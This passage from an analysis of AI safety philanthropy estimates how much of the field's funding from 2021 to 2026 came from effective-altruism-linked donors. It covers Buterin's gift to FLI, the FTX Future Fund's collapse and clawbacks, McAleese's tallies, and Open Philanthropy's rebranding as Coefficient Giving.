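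The affiliates have since been returning the money to FLI. In 2025 the Lightcone Foundation gave FLI $45.2 million, 99% of FLI's income that year. The $21.1 million in contributions for 2024 was probably the same kind of transfer, since FLI says individual and new donors gave only $85,000 and that it covered the rest of its spending from its endowment. Adding up contributions from FLI's filings would therefore count some of Buterin's dollars twice, in 2021 and again in 2024 or 2025.

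Excluding its 2022 grants and a $10 million transfer to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021, FLI spent about $92 million from 2021 to 2025, or about 17% of the $542 million. This is a rough guide to how much of the gift had reached people doing work. It omits FLI's outside grants from 2022 and anything the affiliates or the donor-advised fund gave to others.

Some of the spending also falls outside AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's grants for 2021 included $3.25 million for tools to help people find accurate news. Its *2022 Grants* lists an AI policy fellowship at Berkeley alongside work on nuclear weapons and a project to conserve biodiversity.

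### What the gift does to the 2021 share

McAleese leaves the $665 million gift to FLI out of his chart of yearly funding. He doesn't explain why, but there are good reasons to leave it out. Most tallies add up grants to the people and organisations that do the work, and in 2021 FLI had granted very little of the money. Counting both the gift and FLI's later grants from it would also count the same dollars twice. The gift is also so large that no other donor would be visible on the chart.

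He does include $25 million of cryptocurrency for FLI under "Other". This is probably the multi-year grant programme that FLI announced in 2021 with Buterin's money. If so, the tally already includes a small part of his gift.

Whether the gift is EA money is also debatable. FLI is in the broad count and, according to the EA Forum, has received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from SFF. Buterin is harder to classify. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion* credits members of the movement with encouraging him to sell his joke coins for charity that spring. But its main example is COVID-19 relief in India, and encouraging him to donate doesn't mean they decided where the money went.

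The table below shows how much these choices change the calculated shares. It assumes that funders in the narrow count gave $40 million in 2021, using the 2019 estimate as a stand-in, and that SFF gave $6 million. The outside money consists of two gifts to MIRI, $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Buterin.

| How much of the gift to FLI is counted in 2021 | Narrow count | Broad count, classified by organisation | Broad count, classified by donor |
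|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 70% | 70% |
| FLI's spending that year, without the $10m transfer ($6.1m) | 56% | 73% | 64% |
| The announced grant programme ($25m) | 44% | 78% | 51% |
| All of it, after the 2021 losses ($542m) | 7% | 97% | 8% |
| All of it, at the value in the tax filing ($666m) | 5% | 97% | 6% |

If we count the whole gift in 2021, EA supplied either almost all of that year's money or almost none of it, depending only on whether we classify FLI or Buterin. The amounts from other donors hardly affect this result. Open Philanthropy probably gave more in 2021 than the $40 million stand-in, but doubling that figure raises the narrow share only from 5% to 10% with the full gift included, compared with 61% to 76% without it.

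Counting the money as FLI spends it gives a much more useful figure for who paid for work in 2021. It understates FLI's financial independence, since an organisation with several hundred million dollars in reserve can plan for years without asking another funder for money. Counted this way, Buterin's gift affects the figures for later years more than the figure for 2021, because FLI spent about $16 million in 2023 and $46 million in 2025.

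## The FTX Future Fund's grants and their loss, 2022 to 2024

In late February 2022 a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, joined Open Philanthropy in the field. It lasted less than nine months.

The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Most of the foundation's money came from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out at 20 to earn as much as he could and give it away. Three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded EA. According to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), they planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. The fund's interests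 included AI safety, biological catastrophes, economic growth and EA itself.

### How the fund chose its grants

The fund wanted to test ways of giving away money quickly. Its most unusual test was a regranting programme, which gave people outside the fund budgets to spend within about six months. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) put typical budgets at $250,000 to a few million dollars, though some people later received as little as $100,000. The programme began with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April.

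A regrantor found a project and recommended a grant. Fund staff then checked it for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within three days, and paid the recipient. They were less likely to approve grants to organisations that EA funders already supported, because they wanted to back new projects. The fund paid regrantors according to the quantity and quality of their grants, and did not publish the regrantors' names.

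The table shows what the fund had awarded by June 2022, including some investments. The last column is a calculation.

| How the fund chose the grants | All grants | All causes ($m) | AI grants | AI ($m) | AI as a share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 | 35% |
| Open call for applications | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 | 19% |
| Fund staff | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 | 7% |
| Total | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 | 15% |

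Regrantors directed about half of the Future Fund's AI money but less than a quarter of its money overall. Counting the fund as a single decision-maker obscures their role, though the money was EA-linked whoever chose the recipients.

### What it awarded for AI safety

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $20 million from February to June and about $32 million by August. The largest example is $5 million to the nonprofit Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. Lionel Levine at Cornell University received $1.5 million for alignment theory, and a training programme called ML Safety Scholars received $490,000. AI Impacts received $250,000 for a survey on when AI will exceed human performance. If Elicit is counted as a general research tool rather than AI safety work, the August total falls by almost a sixth.

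The $32 million comes from the fund's database of awards, some of which FTX may not have paid before it failed. Grants to EA organisations suggest that some went unpaid. Fortune (2022) lists $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, a total of $28.9 million. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity through which both received FTX money, got only $26.8 million from FTX in 2022 for all its projects. At least $2.1 million of the two awards was therefore either unpaid or paid through another legal entity.

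McAleese left out awards after 1 August because he expected the bankruptcy process to reverse many of them. The $32 million therefore undercounts the fund's total awards. In October, for example, FTX approved another $1.5 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the AI Alignment Forum and the discussion site LessWrong, and is separate from the Lightcone Foundation that held Vitalik Buterin's money.

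### The fund's share of 2022 awards

Open Philanthropy awarded an estimated $170 million in AI grants from 2020 to 2022. The yearly average, about $57 million, is a rough proxy for its 2022 grants. The Future Fund awarded $32 million in five months, more than half of that average. At the same pace, it would have awarded about $77 million in a full year.

SFF gave roughly $18 million to all causes in 2022, according to Ville and Jona's late-2023 review of EA funding. If $10 million of this was for AI safety, the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can members together added $3 million, and everyone else gave $10 million, then the total for AI safety was $112 million. On these assumptions, the Future Fund awarded 29% of the total, Open Philanthropy 51%, and all funders in the narrow count 82%.

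The estimate of the Future Fund's share depends most on how much Open Philanthropy awarded. The share falls to 21% if Open Philanthropy awarded $100 million and rises to 34% if it awarded $40 million.

### The bankruptcy and the rule on recovering gifts

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, writing that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", Fortune reported. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. New managers and lawyers administered its remaining assets, known as the estate, under a court's supervision to repay customers and other creditors.

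Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a failed company's estate recover payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company made them to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received less than fair value in return. Donors normally get nothing of financial value for a gift, so charities may have to return grants even if they acted honestly and have already spent the money. A separate 90-day rule covers payments to existing creditors, which may be why McAleese chose an August cutoff. But the estate also tried to recover payments made well before August, so the cutoff doesn't separate safe grants from recoverable ones.

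Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks the law should protect nonprofits better. In a discussion of the FTX estate's suit against Lightcone, a commenter replied that a shorter clawback period would encourage failing companies to give large sums to charity just before they collapsed. The commenter also argued that the donations had at least paid for charitable work, while FTX's victims got nothing from them.

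### Who returned the money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests, had received $1.25 million and spent little of it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set aside the full sum. By 2024 it had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs.

ARC could afford this because other supporters were willing to replace the money. Open Philanthropy recommended a $1.25 million grant to ARC in November 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. The matching amount suggests that the grant was a replacement, though this reason does not appear in the grant description.

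The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative announced that it had also returned all its FTX funds. In late 2023 Effective Ventures agreed to pay $26,786,503, all it had received from FTX in 2022 (*Effective Ventures' EV updates*). Very little of that was AI safety money, so subtracting the whole settlement from the $32 million would be a mistake. The US branch's part, $22.5 million, was mostly for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, with about $750,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund.

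Lightcone had spent nearly all of the roughly $4 million it received. It offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate rejected the offer. On 13 May 2024 FTX sued Lightcone and its parent organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, under section 548, as PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) records. The disputed payments ran from 3 March to 3 October 2022 and included a $1 million property deposit that Habryka said Lightcone had never owned.

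In July, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit as "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). They settled later that year for $1.7 million, a little under half of what Lightcone had received. Lightcone spent another 15% of the FTX money on legal fees, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

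These cases are a small part of the recoveries. According to Molly's *FTX Examiner Report*, a court-appointed examiner found that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. FTX's lawyers had started with the largest donations and concluded that pursuing the smallest would probably cost more than it recovered. Leaving those alone spared many recipients, but the estate gave up little money. Of the Future Fund's first 262 grants, 119 were below $50,000, totaling only $2 million.

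### The 2022 shares after the recoveries

No published figure separates AI safety grants from the rest of the $70 million. The calculation below therefore uses several possible amounts for what was left of the fund's $32 million and keeps the other 2022 assumptions unchanged.

| AI safety money left after unpaid and recovered grants | Future Fund's share | Open Philanthropy's share | EA share, narrow count |
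|---|---|---|---|
| $32m (nothing removed) | 29% | 51% | 82% |
| $29m (without ARC's grant and Lightcone's settlement) | 27% | 52% | 82% |
| $16m (half removed) | 17% | 59% | 79% |
| $0 (everything removed) | 0% | 71% | 75% |

The right amount to remove lies between the second row, which ignores repayments by other grantees, and the last row, which ignores that Lightcone and many small recipients kept at least part of their grants. Removing half is a reasonable guess. The $70 million is about 45% of the $157 million that the Future Fund had awarded or expected to award soon as of June 2022, although the estate also recovered FTX donations from outside the fund.

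Even under the most severe assumption, the loss of the field's second-largest funder lowers the EA share by only seven percentage points, because most of the remaining money was also EA-linked. Open Philanthropy's share rises by 20 points.

A recovery also doesn't always mean a project lost its funding. Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million for Lightcone's settlement, two years after Lightcone had done most of the work. In effect, they took over part of FTX's grant, which moves that money out of the narrow count but leaves it in the broad one. Tallinn treated part of the sum as an advance and plans to halve his future donations to Lightcone until the withheld half totals $1.29 million, so some of the cost falls on Lightcone's later work.

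### The investment in Anthropic

FTX also invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic in exchange for shares. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts the Future Fund's AI safety funding at roughly $30 million. Counting the Anthropic investment as philanthropy would raise the narrow EA share for 2022 to 97%, and most of the total would then come from that one share purchase.

After the bankruptcy, Future Fund grantees had to find money to return, while Anthropic kept the $500 million FTX had invested and FTX's shares in the company passed to the bankruptcy estate. The shares became more valuable as Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined total of up to $6 billion in Anthropic. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the estate asked the court for permission to sell the shares at "the most optimal and appropriate time". The estate later sold them for the benefit of creditors.

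### What the loss did to the field

The collapse removed expected money as well as actual grants. Ville and Jona estimated the loss across all causes at several hundred million dollars a year, relative to what people had expected a year earlier. If the Future Fund had ever spent $1 billion in a year, with 15% going to AI, its AI grants would have totaled $150 million, well over twice the stand-in figure for Open Philanthropy.

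Organisations had planned around those expectations. FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. In 2023, Lightcone cut its annual budget from $8 million to $3 million.

By mid-2023 grantmakers were also short of money. The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that July that they had gone from lacking good projects to lacking money within the past month or two. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme with about $5 million to give, received around 600 applications. The Long-Term Future Fund expected to fall $450,000 a month short over the following six months, partly because its relationship with Open Philanthropy was changing.

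FTX was only one cause of the shortage. Ville and Jona also point to the growth of the field, from roughly 20 full-time technical researchers at the end of 2016 to about 300 in September 2022, and to greater agreement about what was worth funding. McAleese had projected that the main EA funders would give about 30% less to AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. Ville and Jona expected a decline but doubted it would be that large, because they thought he had underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving.

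Open Philanthropy had money but not enough people to assess grants. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and she said its AI teams could not evaluate every plausible application. A year earlier, the Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors looking for new projects, so its loss probably hurt small and unfamiliar projects most. Projects came to depend on Open Philanthropy more than its share of funding shows, because those it rejected or never assessed had fewer other places to apply.

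Several new grantmakers tried to fill that gap. Four that started in 2023 committed a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million, though some of this came from existing donors such as Tallinn. SFF made a bigger difference. Ville and Jona expected its giving across all causes to rise from about $18 million in 2022 to between $30 million and $42 million in 2023. If SFF kept to its usual priorities, most of that increase would go to AI safety and could replace a large part of the Future Fund's $32 million. Replacing FTX's money with Tallinn's lowers the EA share on the narrow count and leaves it unchanged on the broad count.

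## The most detailed tally and the money it missed, 2023 and 2024

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* is the most detailed tally for the years around FTX's collapse. McAleese published it in July 2023, later added data for the rest of that year, and updated it again in January 2025 with the 2024 grants available by then. Its written breakdown covers 2023 most fully, the first full year without the Future Fund.

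### How McAleese built it

McAleese counted work on reducing risks from advanced AI because he considers it more neglected, and more important in the long run, than work on near-term harms. That choice led him mainly to EA funders. He took his grant data from the databases of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, all of which are EA-linked on the broad count.

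McAleese published his analysis and the spreadsheet behind his chart, so readers could rework the numbers. One reader noticed that the spreadsheet's moving average gave the latest year less weight than the years before it. McAleese raised that weight from 0.33 to 0.4, which changed the trend line but not the yearly totals.

Removing Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund eliminated the main double counting, but two smaller overlaps probably remain. SFF has also given to the fund, and Giving What We Can suggests it to members who want to support long-term causes, so some donations from SFF and these members may be counted again as the fund's own grants. Neither overlap can be large, because the fund's AI safety grants came to only $4.3 million in 2023.

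McAleese's chart mostly leaves out smaller funds, academic grants, individual donors and the AI companies' own research, so he calls the totals "probably conservative". It also leaves out Longview, which he described to a reader as a smaller funder that seemed to get much of its money from Open Philanthropy. But Longview mostly directs its clients' money, so the tally misses some EA-linked money as well as money from outside the movement.

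The $336 million that McAleese counted from Open Philanthropy since 2017 was 12% of the $2.8 billion it gave to all causes. Its average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, while SFF's was $274,000. Dividing each funder's total by its average gives about 200 grants apiece, so Open Philanthropy gave more almost entirely because its grants were larger.

Open Philanthropy's yearly totals for AI safety are sensitive to how a compiler classifies a few awards. In 2023 it gave $6.9 million to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, and $2.6 million to EleutherAI for research on how models work internally. Those three grants make up 29% of its $46 million for the year. Classifying Epoch AI's work as forecasting rather than safety would cut the total by 15%.

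### The shares for 2023

The amounts below are McAleese's, including the smaller sources that he estimated separately from the chart.

| Source | 2023 ($m) | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | Yes | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | No | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Giving What We Can members | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Other individual donors | 1 | No | No |
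| Two programmes funded by AI companies | 20 | No | No |
| Total | 102.3 | 51.3 | 81.3 |

Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the $80.3 million from the three main funds. Including the other sources brings the total to $102.3 million, and the EA share of that is 50% ($51.3 million) on the narrow count and 79% ($81.3 million) on the broad count.

Researchers could have received little of the industry money in 2023, because the companies announced their two $10 million programmes on 25 October and 14 December. That is a case for leaving those programmes out of the 2023 total. Without them, the EA share is 62% on the narrow count and 99% on the broad count.

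Other amounts are uncertain too. McAleese estimated that other individual donors gave "probably at least" $1 million. Open Philanthropy's $46 million may also be too low. In late 2023, its public database listed about $36 million in AI grants for January to July, a pace of about $62 million a year. Either its grantmaking slowed sharply after July, or McAleese's total omits some grants that Open Philanthropy published later or that he classified differently.

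The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made $9.2 million in grants in 2023, which McAleese's sources for that year do not include. Longview expected to advise on more than $10 million. The table shows how much each of these changes would move the shares. Only the first row includes the industry programmes.

| Change to the 2023 figures | Total ($m) | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry programmes included | 102.3 | 50% | 79% |
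| Industry programmes left out | 82.3 | 62% | 99% |
| Open Philanthropy raised to $62m | 98.3 | 68% | 99% |
| FLI's $9.2m and Longview's $10m added | 101.5 | 60% | 99% |
| Other individual donors raised to $20m | 101.3 | 51% | 80% |

The narrow share stays between 50% and 68%, much lower than the 82% calculated for 2022, mainly because SFF gave much more in 2023. How to classify Jaan Tallinn has therefore become one of the most important choices in the calculation. SFF accounts for the whole difference between the narrow and broad counts in the first two rows, which is 29 percentage points with the industry money and 36 without it.

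The 99% figure is much less reliable. If the industry programmes are excluded, the only money outside the broad count is McAleese's guess of $1 million for other individuals. Raising that guess to $20 million lowers the broad share by 19 points.

### A much larger total for 2024

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving the next month) published an appeal for more donors, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It estimated that philanthropy for reducing climate risk was about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024.

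The lower figure is more than five times the $82 million for 2023. The ratio is approximate, but rounding can't explain a difference that large. Even with climate philanthropy at the bottom of its range and a true ratio of 25, the AI safety total would be $360 million. Open Philanthropy also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the total, because it was arguing that the field had too little money.

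Open Philanthropy's giving accounts for part of the difference. It committed $168 million in 2024 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Field-building means training people and supporting the organisations that bring them into the field. The $168 million is 3.7 times McAleese's figure for 2023, but 22% to 37% of the total that the climate comparison implies. That share is odd for a funder that, in the same appeal, described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy.

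Two gaps need explaining, one between Open Philanthropy's $46 million and $168 million, and another between the $168 million and the $450 million or more for the whole field. Unpublished grants, money from donors Open Philanthropy advised, a wider definition and real growth could each have contributed.

**Unpublished grants** probably explain little of the gap. If Open Philanthropy had given $168 million in 2023 as well, its database would have omitted 73% of the money, which seems unlikely because it publishes most of its grants. The withheld grants could still be large in dollars, and Manifund couldn't determine their total for 2025 either.

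**Advised giving.** The database generally omits grants that Open Philanthropy recommends to donors other than Good Ventures, to avoid taking credit for their giving (Berger, 2025). In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, warned that this made the database an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organization's work.

Other donors accounted for about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit* puts the total at over $640 million across all causes, so other donors' share was about $96 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) supports that estimate by reporting that money from other donors more than doubled to over $200 million the next year.

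Only some of the $96 million can have gone to AI safety. In 2024 Open Philanthropy also launched a four-year, $104 million fund to reduce lead poisoning, with money from Good Ventures and other donors. Late that year, a member of its AI governance team wrote that the organisation had helped move "tens of millions" from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Even if the full $96 million had gone to AI safety, adding it to the $168 million would give only $264 million.

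**A wider definition** probably explains much of the first gap. Open Philanthropy files many grants for training AI safety researchers under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which is separate from its "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" programme. These include $2.4 million in May 2024 for MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors (Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). Open Philanthropy also lists $1.7 million over three years under capacity building for FAR Labs, a shared workspace in Berkeley. A tally of only the AI programme would miss both grants, but the $168 million figure covers field-building.

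Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to technical AI safety in 2024, according to the 2025 letter, or 27% of the $168 million total. McAleese's figure for 2023 is also $46 million, but it includes policy and other AI safety work, so the match doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's AI giving stayed flat.

The $168 million may also exclude grants for AI governance, the work on laws, policies and company rules, since its description does not mention them. Open Philanthropy had a separate team for governance, and in a 2023 job advertisement it set the team a goal of distributing over $100 million a year. If the $168 million excludes governance and the team met its goal, Open Philanthropy's AI giving was at least $268 million.

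Some of the increase was surely real. In a review of 2023, Berger, writing as albrgr (2024), announced that Open Philanthropy had revised its priorities and would expand its work on global catastrophic risks. But it directed about $640 million across all causes in 2024, slightly less than the $700 million it had planned to give in 2023, so any extra money for AI had to come from other causes.

Berger also wrote that Open Philanthropy's rate of spending on technical research in 2024 "was too slow" and that the organisation was now trying to catch up. It had struggled to hire senior specialists, and disappointing results from earlier grants had made its staff slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive. Growth alone could explain the field's total only if philanthropy for AI safety had increased more than fivefold in the year that its largest funder considered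 itself behind.

### Whether the known funders add up to $450 million

The table below combines these explanations. The cautious column uses the $168 million and rough figures for other known funders. The generous column also assumes that governance was separate and reached $100 million, and that all of the advised money went to AI safety.

| Source of 2024 money | Cautious ($m) | Generous ($m) |
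|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's stated total | 168 | 168 |
| AI governance, if separate | 0 | 100 |
| Other donors whom Open Philanthropy advised | 0 | 96 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, at its 2023 level | 30 | 30 |
| Longview | 30 | 30 |
| FLI's total spending | 17 | 17 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 10 | 10 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 5 | 5 |
| Giving What We Can members and other individuals | 2 | 2 |
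| Total | 262 | 458 |

Two of these estimates come from Manifund. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so $30 million is close to the most it could have directed in 2024. AISTOF had raised $30 million over three years, which the table spreads evenly across those years. The Long-Term Future Fund's figure comes from its plan to spend $8.4 million on all causes in 2024.

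The generous total barely reaches the bottom of the range, and it probably counts some money twice. Open Philanthropy introduces some of the donors it advises to Longview and AISTOF, so the same gift could appear in two rows. The $168 million may already include governance or advised money. Reaching the middle of the range, $600 million, would take at least another $140 million from donors not in the table.

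Perhaps those donors exist, and the estimate includes foundations whose AI work falls partly in the wide field, or private gifts that Open Philanthropy's staff knew about through their work. Or the climate comparison may be too rough to use this way. The appeal does not break its estimate down by funder, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

The EA share for 2024 depends on who gave the missing money. In the cautious column, narrow-count funders gave $204 million. With a field total of $450 million, the narrow share was 45% if outsiders gave all of the missing money and 87% if narrow-count funders did. With a total of $750 million, the narrow share was 27% if outsiders gave all of the missing money.

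### Why EA databases make EA funders look dominant

The estimates are uncertain partly because compilers can find EA-linked grants more easily than others. EA-linked funders tend to publish their grants and label them as work on AI risk, so a compiler can find 200 of them in one database. A foundation outside the movement may make one relevant grant and, like the Packard Foundation, list it under another cause, so finding 200 such grants could mean searching the records of 200 foundations.

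This is a selection effect. A tally of EA funders' databases will mostly contain EA money whatever the true share is, because the compiler finds a larger fraction of that money than of everyone else's. If the true EA share is *s*, and the compiler finds a fraction *p* of EA money and *q* of other money, then:

share in the tally = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + *q*(1 − *s*))

If a tally included, for illustration, 90% of the EA money but only 10% of the rest, the EA share it reported would depend little on the true share.

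| True EA share | Share in the tally |
|---|---|
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% |

The share could therefore be above 90% whether EA dominates the field or supplies slightly more than half of its money. The 99% broad share for 2023 is almost no help in deciding which is true, because all three large funders in that calculation were on the list of EA-linked funders from the start. The cautious column for 2024 has the same problem, because $261 million of its $262 million came from funders and donors in the broad count.

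The effect is weaker on the narrow count, since SFF is in the databases but is not EA-linked by that definition. The effect also doesn't explain Open Philanthropy's lead over the other funds. McAleese counted all of them from their own records, so 57% is a reasonable estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of the three funds' money, but a poor one of its share of the field.

There is some truth in the reply that compilers use these databases because people in the field already know that EA funders are the largest. Open Philanthropy had few rivals when it entered the field, and ten years later its staff still described the field's money as concentrated. McAleese also looked for money elsewhere, and found little besides the companies' programmes and government grants. But he didn't search non-EA foundations systematically, and his model of hidden money for AI safety research at universities gave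 a range of $220,000 to $64 million. He chose about $1 million a year from that range as a conservative guess.

A compiler can avoid the selection effect by starting with the organisations that do the work and finding out where their income came from. The Centre for Effective Altruism's tally for 2014 to 2017 started with the organisations but mostly did not identify their sources of income, which are needed to calculate the EA share.

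## Coefficient Giving's new name, outside donors and larger budget, 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy published its appeal for more AI safety donors in October 2025 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November. Both steps were part of a plan to direct money from many donors rather than mainly from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The plan makes the EA share harder to estimate, because people with no ties to EA can now fund AI safety groups through an organisation that grew out of it.

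### Why the name changed

For most of its history the organisation had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), and many outsiders thought the two were the same. It had stayed separate from Good Ventures because its leaders had always meant to advise other donors too, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained. By early 2025 advising other donors had become a regular part of its work, and its leaders wanted a name that showed this.

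The name change also had smaller reasons. Coefficient Giving wrote on the EA Forum that some journalists had come to meetings thinking Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI, and that some potential grantees had confused it with the Open Society Foundations. The word "open" also referred partly to an early habit of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with experts, which became impractical as the organisation grew.

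The main practical change is that each old programme is now a fund open to outside donors. Coefficient Giving modelled these funds on a 2024 fund against lead poisoning, to which twelve partners committed over $125 million. A donor who cares about AI but not farm animals can give just to the AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving accepts that donors' choices may shift its spending away from the mix its staff would prefer.

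Each fund has its own web page, which lists featured grants and the donors who agree to be named. Coefficient Giving no longer uses the name Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, and has split that programme's work between the AI fund and a Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which also supports the EA community. The new AI fund will therefore look larger than the old AI programme even if the grants are the same as before. Including the whole Opportunities Fund in an estimate, as Manifund does for 2025, adds some work that isn't about AI.

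Little else changed because of the new name. The capacity-building team kept its members, structure and work. Staff still choose causes that are important, neglected and tractable (meaning more money could lead to real progress), and Good Ventures remains the main donor and plans to give more. Some staff left in 2025 for other reasons. Coefficient Giving reported that three long-serving AI strategy researchers left, including Ajeya Cotra, and that the team that works with outside donors grew from two people to ten.

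### What it says about effective altruism

Coefficient Giving said on the EA Forum that its relationship with EA had not changed. It still sees EA as a community that shares many of its goals, and it will keep funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Coefficient Giving's leaders distance themselves more from the EA movement when they talk to the press. Tuna said that most of the organisation's funding partners are not part of the EA community, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Asked about the EA label in Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Alexander Berger said it had "a lot of baggage at this point". He added that EA's goal of using reason and evidence to help others was still "pretty core" to the organisation's work, that many of its staff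 come from outside EA, and that it funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

These statements are compatible because the organisation has kept its ideas and grants but uses the effective altruism label less. It remains EA-linked on the narrow count, which does not depend on the label.

The classification matters because Coefficient Giving is so large. In the 2023 figures, excluding the two programmes funded by AI companies, reclassifying it alone as non-EA would cut the narrow share from 62% to 6%.

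### The case for more funders

Coefficient Giving had said that it and Good Ventures accounted for a "concentrated share" of the field's money, and in its October appeal it argued that other funders could correct its blind spots. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) was already making grants in technical safety research, where Coefficient Giving had been slow to expand.

Good Ventures also turns down some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding. For instance, some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. Who funds a policy group also affects its influence. A right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors.

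Many of the strongest grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single funder. If a group limits Good Ventures to about half of its income, each new dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to give roughly one more. Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

For these reasons, and because it thinks the whole field is underfunded, Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. "Marginal" here refers to the least valuable grants Good Ventures is willing to make, not its average grant.

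Matching alone could account for much of the multiple. Suppose a group uses money 1.5 times as well as Good Ventures' marginal grants do. If a marginal Good Ventures dollar does 1 unit of good, an outside dollar given to this group does 1.5. If the outside dollar also draws a dollar from Good Ventures, that second dollar does 1.5 units instead of 1, which adds another 0.5. The outside donor has then added 2 units, twice the marginal value. For a group that is *k* times as good, the multiple is 2*k* − 1, so a multiple of five requires a group that is three times as good.

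That calculation is only an illustration, because Coefficient Giving doesn't show how it arrived at its range. Coefficient Giving also has an interest in the answer, since its staff find the opportunities, estimate how good they are, and want donors to follow their advice. But the advice is free, and the appeal also directs donors to AISTOF and Longview, which choose grants independently. The arguments about political fit and limits on any one funder are convincing even without the multiple.

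Some grantees still lack a diverse set of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, in 2025. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reports that one Coefficient Giving award that September was worth $28,675,000 over three years. That award would be less than half of the year's commitments only if they totaled more than $57 million, nearly twice the figure in the headline.

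### How much outside donors give to AI safety

Coefficient Giving does not publish how much of the AI safety money it directs comes from donors other than Good Ventures. Across all causes, it directed more than $200 million from these donors in 2025, about a fifth of its total that year. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that more donors were "joining all the time".

In November 2025 The Chronicle of Philanthropy put outside donors' giving over the previous two years at more than $300 million, mostly for global health. That leaves at most about $150 million for AI and every other cause, including pandemics, farm animals and economic growth, so outside donors did not necessarily provide a fifth of the AI money as well.

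In October 2025 Coefficient Giving was advising over 20 individuals who gave "significant amounts" to AI safety and security. It invites enquiries from people who give at least $250,000 a year. Twenty people giving that minimum would provide $5 million a year, which is a rough lower limit for these donors' giving.

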